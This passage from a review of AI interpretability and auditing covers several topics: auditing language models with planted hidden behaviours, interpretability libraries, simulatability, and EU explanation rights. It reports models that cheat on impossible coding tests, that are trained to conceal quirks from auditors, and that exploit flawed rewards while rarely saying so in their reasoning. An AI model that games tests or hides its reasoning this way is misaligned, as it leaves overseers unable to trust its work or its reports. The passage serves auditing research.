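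How a model was trained had a large effect on how hard it was to audit. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest models, which were trained on documents with the weaker method, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which were trained on conversations with the stronger one. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers refined the tools on 12 of the models, all trained with the weaker method.

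### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They found three causes:

- **The investigator doesn't use the tool well.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the program never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.
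- **The tool distracts the investigator.** After reading the automated test conversations, the program questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the program followed up these false leads.
- **The investigator misreads the evidence.** One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the program asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

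The evidence did help when it suggested a specific question. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When made to write the user's messages, it wrote as users from Anthropic, so the auditing program compared how the model treated people from different companies. The program then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. For a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though this was one of the models the researchers had used to refine their tools.

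A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, but the results still show why a tool's output isn't enough to evaluate it. Evaluators also need to measure whether an investigator who doesn't know the answer reaches a correct conclusion using the tool.

### When the model's reasoning states the bias

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied what makes a planted behaviour easy to find. They trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions. Some versions chose rheumatoid arthritis more often for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. They trained the model only on answer choices, so any reasoning it wrote came from its earlier training. An auditing program received ten biased answers and could ask further questions,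 and a language model graded the program's conclusion from 1 to 5.

Across 163 models, the grades correlated closely with the *verbalisation rate*, the share of biased answers for which the model's written reasoning explicitly used the bias. The correlation was 0.79 when the auditor worked only from the model's text. Some of it could come from differences between the three biases, since auditors recovered the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. The correlation also doesn't prove that making a model state its bias more often would raise the grades. But the connection is unsurprising, because an auditor can identify the bias directly from reasoning such as "the patient is Asian, so a lower dose is appropriate".

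Results on a benchmark of this kind therefore depend on how often the test models verbalise their bias, as well as on the quality of the tools. A tool that reads activations has little to add if the models often verbalise their bias, but may look much better if they never do. Benchmarks should report verbalisation rates and include a comparison in which the auditor only reads the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave the auditor the model's text in every test, and all three tools that used activations helped with the racial bias. For the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the average grade by 0.21.

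Training can also damage a test model in ways that its rate of planted behaviour doesn't reveal. One earlier set of models had learned to answer "yes" or "no" to questions about buying a car, and a model from that set gave no explanation even when asked for one. Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the parameters part of the way back towards the original model:

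$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1$$

Here $W_0$ is the original parameters, $W_1$ is the parameters after training, and $q$ is the share of the change to keep. For one model with the age bias, a $q$ of 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, while 0.6 or less reduced it too far. Values of $q$ between 0.6 and 0.8 let a developer undo some of the damage and still have a behaviour to find.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

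The most serious objection to these tests is that training on one narrow topic may leave marks that ordinary training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 test models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, subtracted one version's activations from the other's at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. The average difference often revealed the planted behaviour, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When they amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about baking methods.

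An investigating program that could see these results was more than twice as good as chat-only programs at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making cakes slightly more prominent everywhere. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the behaviour less well.

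Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in models with about one billion parameters. They adjusted the training within each model family so that the quirk appeared about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find with any method. They applied four tools that read or alter activations to 61 models.

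In the most realistic method, the researchers repeated the original preference training of OLMo 2, an open model, changing only some of the data to favour the quirk. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those with a quirk added afterwards. Quirks were much harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. No other ranking of training methods held across quirks, tools and model types, so the best tool for one set of test models may not be the best for another.

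These results make AuditBench's 58 per cent an unreliable forecast for deployed models, but they don't show that planted behaviours are always easier to find. Researchers often train test models to conceal their behaviour, while users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins without any tools. The hard part of OpenAI's investigations was finding the cause, which only Anthropic's blind audit scored.

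Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool that fails on a test model that has lost general knowledge may therefore still work on one that has kept it.

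The best reply to the objection is to vary how researchers plant the behaviour and see which results hold, as AuditBench does with its four recipes. Each attempt at realism needs its own checks. Wang and colleagues found that mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, a common remedy for readable traces, changed the style of the models' reasoning in all six of their comparisons. In one case, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning used bullet points, up from 1.5 per cent in the original model.

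### Many objectives, one behaviour

Even in a perfectly realistic test, the model's outputs may not be enough to identify its objective. A model that had learned all 52 behaviours separately could give the same answers as one whose objective was to score well with reward models. This problem, called *non-identifiability*, affects attempts to calculate the reward behind a model's behaviour.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. Such methods usually return a single reward, even if others fit equally well. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a probability distribution over possible rewards.

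The method uses pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from a model before reinforcement learning and one from the model after it, and assumes that the reward favours the second. An encoder turns each answer $o$ into a list of numbers $\phi(o)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$. For any weights $\theta$, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward gap between two answers into the probability of preferring the later model's answer, as in a reward model. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weights that predict the observed pairs well and lowers the probability of the rest.

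A made-up example shows which evidence narrows the distribution. Suppose the only features are politeness and brevity, and three sets of weights start out equally likely: (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If the later model's answer is one unit more polite and one unit briefer, all three sets give it a reward advantage of 2 and a probability of 88 per cent, so even a thousand such pairs would leave them equally likely. If the later answer is instead one unit more polite but one unit longer, the three sets give it probabilities of 88, 50 and 12 per cent. After one such pair, the sets themselves have probabilities of 59, 33 and 8 per cent, and after five, the first has 94 per cent. An auditor should therefore look for prompts on which the candidate rewards disagree.

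Bou and colleagues tested the method on models with up to about one billion parameters. They knew what the method should find because they had trained the later models to lower a toxicity classifier's score. They divided the pairs into five rounds and started each round from the previous round's distribution. For a Llama model, the distribution narrowed every round, and its predictions of which answer came from the later model improved.

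The narrowing by itself is weak evidence. With this formula and the researchers' way of approximating the distribution, a fully fitted result can only become narrower as pairs are added, even if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of these features. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between the method's uncertainty about a text and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation also follows from the formula, because uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect on texts with extreme feature values.

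A better test is to retrain the earlier model with the inferred reward. Training with the first round's reward produced repetitive, broken text that avoided toxic words but didn't answer sensibly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier and kept the text fluent. They were therefore useful substitutes, but another reward that penalised toxicity might have done equally well, so the result doesn't prove that the method found the original one.

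The published version also includes a test on preferences for helpful answers. But the researchers already had toxicity and helpfulness in mind as objectives when they chose the data, and the method assumes that a weighted sum of an answer's features can represent them. Such a sum would probably miss a rule like "do whatever reward models are said to like", because that rule depends on the text about reward models in the model's training data.

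## The software libraries and what they decide for the user

In AuditBench, the investigating program often used working tools poorly. People have a related problem because most run attribution methods through a software library whose developers have chosen the settings, and some of those settings change which word, document or feature ranks highest.

### How a library reads and changes a run

Most of these libraries build on PyTorch, the Python framework in which researchers write most open models. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, such as layers and attention blocks. A *hook* is a function that the user attaches to a module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's output when the module finishes. The hook can save a copy of the output or return different numbers, which the rest of the model uses instead. Steering only requires replacing the output, while activation patching requires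 saving activations from one run and inserting them into another.

*Caching* means saving the activations of a whole run, which takes a lot of memory. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, one copy of the residual stream per layer for a 1,000-token prompt comes to 131 million numbers, or 262 megabytes at two bytes each. The attention weights take more memory, because every head has a weight for each pair of tokens. With 32 heads per layer, they fill about 2 gigabytes, and doubling the prompt's length quadruples this amount.

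To compute gradients, PyTorch records the operations of the forward run and then applies the chain rule in reverse. Libraries can read the gradient at any internal point during this backward pass. PyTorch keeps each part of the record in memory until the backward pass reaches it, so a model that fits on a graphics card for ordinary use may not fit when used with gradient methods.

Training data attribution can take far more storage. One gradient for a model with eight billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes, so the gradients of a million training examples would fill 16 petabytes. Libraries can compress each gradient immediately and write only the result to disk. At 4,000 numbers per example, the compressed gradients take 8 gigabytes. But the user has to choose the compression in advance, and changing it later means running all the examples through the model again.

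### Libraries for each job

Captum is the general PyTorch library for input attribution. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) counts more than 35 methods in it. SHAP is a separate package that estimates Shapley values. Inseq applies attribution methods, mostly Captum's, to models that generate text. Interpreto 0.4.20 offers eleven attribution methods for both classifiers and text generators, along with insertion and deletion tests. It can also find concepts in a layer, label them and estimate their effect on the output. It can measure how well the concepts reconstruct the activations, but it can't yet evaluate the labels or the estimated effects.

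Poupart compared Captum with his own library, TDHook, which was up to twice as fast on integrated gradients with several target outputs. Captum takes the gradient of one number at a time, which is slower but uses less memory. Poupart checked that the two libraries gave consistent results, so the comparison concerns speed and memory, not faithfulness.

For work on a model's internals, TransformerLens provides caching and hooks with the same names for every model. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic, out of frustration with the open tools available. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new way of loading models that covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026 and plans to remove the old loader in the next major version.

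With plain hooks, a researcher writes a separate function for each point of access. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduces nnsight, which replaces these functions with a single block of ordinary Python that reads and edits activations in the order the model computes them. nnsight, now at version 0.8.4, works with any PyTorch model, but Poupart finds no ready-made interpretability methods in it, so users have to write or borrow their own. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a layer on top of nnsight that gives modules the same names across models and supplies a few common methods.

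SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders, and circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs. Lin and colleagues reported updates to both in April 2026. Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse features and build graphs without writing code. It remains active, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists the Jacobian lens among the site's newer tools.

The libraries for training data attribution implement methods described earlier. Kronfluence computes influence functions with EK-FAC, and LogIX implements LoGra. Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, builds a searchable store of gradients, while dattri provides several methods through one interface so that users can compare them.

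Reward-lens (version 1.0.0) is an interpretability library for reward models. Nadaf built it on Hugging Face's Transformers, the library most people use to run open models, because TransformerLens's attribution tools assume an unembedding, which reward models lack. Reward-lens returns attribution scores and intervention results as separate object types, so that users are less likely to report a score as a cause.

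### One analysis from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to know why Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, completes "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". The first decision is which outputs to explain. By default, circuit-tracer traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already make up 95 per cent of the probability. Hanna and colleagues report that the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1 per cent, "not" 7.7 and "the" 5.3, so the default would also explain why the model might have written "not". A user who cares about the choice of city would do better to ask for the difference between two logits, which the library also supports.

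In the pseudocode below, a component is the output of one MLP at one token position, and `run` is a pass through the model with hooks attached.

```
model = load("Gemma 2 2B")
A = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
B = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Oakland is"
```

gap(logits) = logits["Austin"] - logits["Sacramento"]

# 1. Attribution: estimate the effect of every swap
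act_A, grad = run(model, A, save=components, gradient_of=gap)
act_B       = run(model, B, save=components)
for c in components:
    score[c] = sum((act_B[c] - act_A[c]) * grad[c])
top = component with the most negative score

# 2. Intervention: make the swap and measure it
effect(c) = gap(run(model, A, overwrite c with act_B[c]))
            - gap(run(model, A))

# 3. Random control
compare effect(top) with effect(c) for 20 random c
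```

The random controls should come from the last two token positions, which leaves 52 components in the model's 26 layers. Gemma splits each prompt into eleven tokens, including a start marker, and nine of them come before the city. A language model's activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at those nine positions are the same for both prompts, and swapping them has no effect. Drawing controls from every position would therefore make almost any component look important.

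The top component may also have a large effect without identifying an intermediate step such as "Texas". Overwriting the first layer at "Dallas", for example, comes close to replacing the word itself. Because the user picked the component for its large estimated effect on this prompt, a fairer test keeps the component fixed and repeats the swap with new pairs of cities. If the swap works only for Dallas and Oakland, the user has learned little about how the model handles capitals in general.

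Hanna and colleagues ran a version of this analysis with features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, and limited the change to layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the most likely token at 30.3 per cent, and "Austin" fell to 8.7 per cent. They report no control in which they changed unrelated features by the same factors. A random disruption would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento", but it could explain part of the fall in "Austin".

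In their second example, the model continued the Spanish for "Michael Jordan plays" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they reversed the features for Spanish and doubled their strength, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed as intended, but the model also named a team that Jordan never played for. One sampled continuation isn't enough to tell whether the intervention caused the mistake.

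Checking attribution scores by patching takes much longer than computing them. On Nadaf's hardware, attribution for one pair of answers took about 10 seconds, while patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes. Patching only the top component and twenty controls would take roughly a third of that time.

### Defaults that change the answer

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and Captum uses zeros unless the user supplies something else. For a language model, this usually means an embedding of zeros, which corresponds to no word. The padding token is a common alternative. As in the sentiment example, the scores depend on this choice, so two people can get different results from the same method on the same sentence. Relevance propagation results can similarly depend on the choice of rules, as Poupart found when he used it to estimate the effects of activation patching in GPT-2.

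Some defaults change the model's parameters before the analysis begins. The old TransformerLens loader *centred* the unembedding, which subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit. This doesn't affect the probabilities, but it changes direct logit attribution. Suppose the vocabulary is again just "Austin", "Houston" and "Sacramento", and a layer adds 2 to all three logits. The layer's score for "Austin" is 2 without centring and 0 with it. The 0 makes more sense because the layer didn't favour any of the cities. The score for "Austin" minus "Houston" is 0 either way, which is another reason to explain the difference between two logits rather than a single logit.

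The new loader leaves the parameters unchanged. TransformerLens's migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour and tells users to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` if their analysis depends on the old processing. Someone who updates the loading line of an old script but forgets to add this call may get different attributions for the same model, with no error message.

Until version 3, TransformerLens also ran its own reimplementation of each model. Dumas argues that this introduces numerical differences from the original, but doesn't measure them. Larson acknowledges that any divergence could cause bugs. The new loader removes this risk by wrapping the Hugging Face version instead, but it leaves users exposed to changes in Hugging Face's code. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of inside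 a tuple, a kind of Python list. Old code that took the first item of the tuple could now get only the activations of the first prompt in a batch. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

nnterp caught it on the first day because it tests every model as it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers doesn't break the order of cause and effect. Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not guarantees. A hook on the wrong module could pass all four if that module's output had the right shape.

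For training data attribution, an important setting is whether to rescale every gradient to the same length. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), a short fragment's is (0.1, 0) and a long document's is (3, 4). The dot products with the query are 0.1 for the fragment and 3 for the document, so the document ranks first. After rescaling, the scores are 1 and 0.6, and the fragment ranks first. Sindlinger and colleagues attributed the short fragments among their top results to this step. Without rescaling, a few examples with unusually large gradients can dominate the results for every query.

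Reduced precision can erase small effects. Many people run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight binary digits of precision. Between 16 and 32, the format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.2 and 20.3 both become 20.25. Methods that subtract two nearly equal results are the most vulnerable. An easy check is to repeat a few prompts in 32-bit precision, where the steps in that range are about two millionths.

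With sparse features, the user's choice of dictionary limits what an explanation can contain. If the dictionary has no feature for something the model represents, no setting in circuit-tracer will make it appear. Nadaf estimates that training a dictionary takes 8 to 24 hours for a single layer of an eight-billion-parameter reward model, which would be 11 to 32 days for all 32 layers on one graphics card. Most users therefore download dictionaries instead. Circuit-tracer needs a transcoder for every MLP. Hanna and colleagues list per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the Gemma and Llama models. SAELens now includes a benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features, so developers can measure how many of them a type of sparse autoencoder recovers. It is less certain whether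 the result predicts performance on a real model, where nobody knows the true features.

Ready-made test data can mislead too. The bias scan in reward-lens compares pairs of answers and reports the average difference in reward divided by its spread. The built-in set has three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. A single pair has no spread, so the scan reported an infinite effect for repetition. It also reported that Skywork penalises confident wording (−2.08) and ArmoRM rewards it (+2.40), but two pairs are far too few to establish that. Nadaf warns about this and recommends that users supply their own pairs.

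### What the user needs access to

| Libraries | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| SHAP, and the methods in Captum and Interpreto that only remove words | A way to run the model and score its answers |
| Gradient methods in Captum, Inseq and Interpreto | The parameters |
| TransformerLens, nnsight, nnterp | The parameters |
| SAELens, circuit-tracer | The parameters and a feature dictionary |
| Bergson, Kronfluence, LogIX, dattri | The parameters and the training data |
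| reward-lens | The reward model's parameters |

For a closed model, only the first row is available. If the service returns text without probabilities, the user has to sample many answers and count how often the one in question appears. With 100 samples per version of the prompt and a rate near 50 per cent, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Testing each sentence of a 20-sentence prompt this way takes 2,100 answers. Nadaf notes that reward-lens, like every other tool that needs a model's parameters, cannot be used on reward models inside companies' training pipelines.

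Remote services help people who lack the hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an nnsight experiment on a laptop, adds `remote=True`, and NDIF runs it and returns the saved values. Neuronpedia builds attribution graphs for a few small models in the browser. Both services work only with the models they host.

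The same design could let an auditor run an experiment on a closed model without receiving its parameters. The developer would have to restrict what the experiment can save, because nnsight can read parameters as well as activations. An outsider could then do activation patching, but could do training data attribution only if the developer also ran the gradient computations on its own corpus.

Openly documented models remove more of the barriers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and parameters of its OLMo models, and the Tülu 3 recipe includes its preference data. An outsider can compute influence scores, remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain, or audit both the preference data and the model trained on it. But Sun and colleagues' features didn't transfer well even between two reward models of the same architecture, so conclusions about OLMo are at best hypotheses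 about a closed model.

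## Whether the results let people understand and contest a decision

An applicant refused a loan by a bank's model rarely has access to the model's parameters or training data and has to rely on the bank's explanation. That explanation is useful if it helps the applicant predict what the model would do in other cases, notice a mistake or argue for a different result, but even a faithful attribution may not help with any of these.

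### Predicting the next decision

*Simulatability* is the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Researchers measure what the explanations add:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}$$

If a bank refuses 70 per cent of applicants, someone who always guesses "refused" is right 70 per cent of the time without understanding the decisions. If people guess 80 per cent of decisions correctly after studying the explanations and 70 per cent without them, the gain is 10 percentage points.

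*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. The counterfactual version is a better test of whether an explanation conveys how the model decides. Suppose a model rejects every applicant who has missed a payment, but its explanations cite low income. The two often occur together, so people who believe the explanations will predict many decisions correctly in forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, they will be wrong about an applicant whose income is raised but whose missed payment stays on record.

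Forward simulation is also too easy if the explanation gives away the answer, as "refused because of a missed payment" does. Hase and Bansal avoided this in a 2020 experiment by showing participants explanations only while they were learning, then testing them on new inputs. They asked 32 trained undergraduates to predict how models would classify film reviews and census records, using five explanation methods. LIME improved predictions on the census records by about 11 points, and a method based on typical examples helped in the counterfactual test. They found no clear benefit in the other cases. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

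Tests that delete words or features assume that a more faithful attribution is also more useful to people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment that can check this assumption. Participants predict how a simulated AI will classify graphs of values over time, using a heatmap that is supposed to mark the part that determined the class. The researchers know which part determined it, so they can make the heatmap overlap with that part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Every group gets a heatmap, so the comparison measures the effect of its correctness, not the effect of having an explanation.

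Human studies are slow, and some researchers use a second model in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one such model on each type of explanation and another without any, then compares how well they predict the original model's outputs. These stand-ins have the same architecture as the model they predict, so explanations that would confuse a person may still improve their predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can also predict outputs without using the explanations. For example, a stand-in that has already learned the capital of Texas will predict "Austin" even if the explanation is nonsense.

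### More trust without better judgement

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, crowd workers judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

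*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found a similar effect with language models in an experiment where 308 people answered factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the reply gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when they didn't make the answer more accurate.

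Participants in these experiments were deciding whether to rely on an AI's advice, whereas a refused applicant has a reason to look for faults. The same effect could still make an applicant give up a justified complaint. It could also affect a bank employee reviewing the refusal, who sees a recommendation and an explanation, much like the participants did.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

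The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

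An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice, however, held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, and the complexity of the system didn't excuse the company from providing an explanation. The Court said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

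The Court of Justice of the European Union added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court offered it as one possibility and left the decision to the Vienna court. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, summarises the general standard as letting people understand which of their data the company used and how.

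The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard, because a plausible account of some other procedure wouldn't satisfy them. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had sent the customer. But someone who receives only a short explanation may not be able to tell whether it is true. If the company claims that the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude such information from disclosure.

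The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation in *Article 86* (European Commission). It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including systems for assessing creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must provide these explanations, even if another company built the system.

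The EU AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, as the GDPR right does, so it could apply when a loan officer considers a score before refusing an application. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The starting date of the right to an explanation is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems listed in the annex to 2 December 2027, but did not amend or postpone Article 86. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but a lender could argue that no system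 is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Another amendment may exclude many existing systems. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps using the same model might therefore never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates.

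### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a lender uses monthly income $I$ and monthly debt repayments $D$, both in hundreds of euros, and the number of missed payments $M$. It calculates

$$s = I - 2D - 5M$$

and accepts applicants who score at least 10. An applicant who earns €2,400, repays €600 and has missed one payment scores 24 − 12 − 5 = 7, so the lender refuses her.

Feature scores compare the applicant with a baseline, here a typical applicant who earns €2,800, repays €400, has missed no payments and scores 20. Shapley values and integrated gradients both split the 13-point difference into −4 for income, −4 for repayments and −5 for the missed payment. She learns that the missed payment counted most, so she might check whether the record is correct. She doesn't learn how close she came to being accepted or what change would have been enough.

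She may not know the baseline either. If the baseline were a typical applicant who also earned €2,400, her income would get a score of zero, even though a higher income would have got her the loan. For complex models, the impossibility theorem discussed earlier means she may not be able to tell from such scores whether earning slightly more would help.

A counterfactual statement could be "with an income of €2,700 you would have been accepted". The lender can check this by running the model once with the new income, which gives 27 − 12 − 5 = 10. A language model that gives different answers to the same input would need many runs. The lender could also say that she would have been accepted with repayments of €450, or without the missed payment, with a score of 12. If the missed payment is an error, the statement about it gives her a strong argument for reversing the decision.

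But the lender chooses which counterfactual to give. A true statement about income could hide the effect of the wrongly recorded payment, or of an address if the model used one. With a more complicated model, an applicant could be accepted at €2,700 and refused at €2,900, so the statement doesn't guarantee the result at any other income. It may also stop being true if the lender changes the model before she reapplies.

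Suppose a lender learned its scoring formula from past loans. An influence function could identify the ten borrowers whose records did most to lower an applicant's score. If one of their defaults turned out to be a recording error, the list could help an auditor correct the model. It wouldn't tell the applicant which of her own details mattered, and it would contain other people's financial data, so a court or data protection authority might have to examine it for her.

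| Explanation | What the applicant can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | See which details counted against her and check them for errors | What change would reverse the refusal |
| One counterfactual | See one change that would have been enough | Other details that could have changed the result |
| Influential training examples | Question whether past cases were recorded correctly | How the model used her own data |

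The counterfactual comes closest to the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, especially if the lender lists all the data it used and gives the smallest change to each item that would have reversed the decision. Here the lender could write, "We used your income, debt repayments and missed payments. We would have accepted you with an income of €2,700, repayments of €450 or no missed payment." The applicant could then work out that €300 more in income has the same effect as €150 less in repayments. The lender would still need to show that it had left nothing out.

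### The model's own written reasoning

Most chatbot users never see feature scores or counterfactuals. They ask the model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This text is easy to understand, but the model produces it like any other output, with no guarantee that it describes the computation behind the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the two separate routes in its attribution graph.

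In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested the reasoning that models write before answering. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "A", which made the models more likely to choose "A" on a new question. They read 426 explanations for answers that followed such biases, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave ordinary-sounding arguments for the wrong option.

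Newer models are trained to reason before they answer, but the reasoning they write out still often omits what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where flawed rewards gave high scores to wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in almost every case, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

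These figures don't mean that most reasoning is false, because a model can use a short hint without writing anything down, whereas a long calculation may require written steps. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that reading a model's reasoning was much more effective for detecting misbehaviour than reading only its actions and final answers. Its *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning much less reliably than instructions about their final answers. This suggests that models would find it hard to disguise their reasoning on request. But the reasoning may still omit factors that affected the answer, and an applicant needs to know about those.

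Written reasoning can still help people predict a model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to measure how useful a model's explanations of itself are, comparing the predictions that human users and language models make with and without them. A lender could test its own model's explanations in a similar way. If the model gives a missed payment as the reason for a refusal, the lender can remove that payment from the application and run the model again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason isn't enough to explain the decision.

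### Should the model be simple enough to read?

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build models people can read directly, so that no separate explanation has to be checked. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. One that matches only 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows in advance which one. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When data comes in meaningful columns, such as income and past defaults, she finds that short lists of rules or simple point scores often do about as well as complicated models.

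In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain complicated models that predict loan repayment. Rudin's team instead submitted a model people could read, and it was about as accurate as the complicated ones.

The argument is harder to apply to text. No short list of rules can write a reply or summarise a medical history, and even language models designed to be interpretable have readable parts only at certain steps. A lender could still use a language model to extract income and debts from an applicant's documents, then make the decision with a readable formula. The applicant could check the extracted figures for errors, even though the extraction itself is hard to explain.

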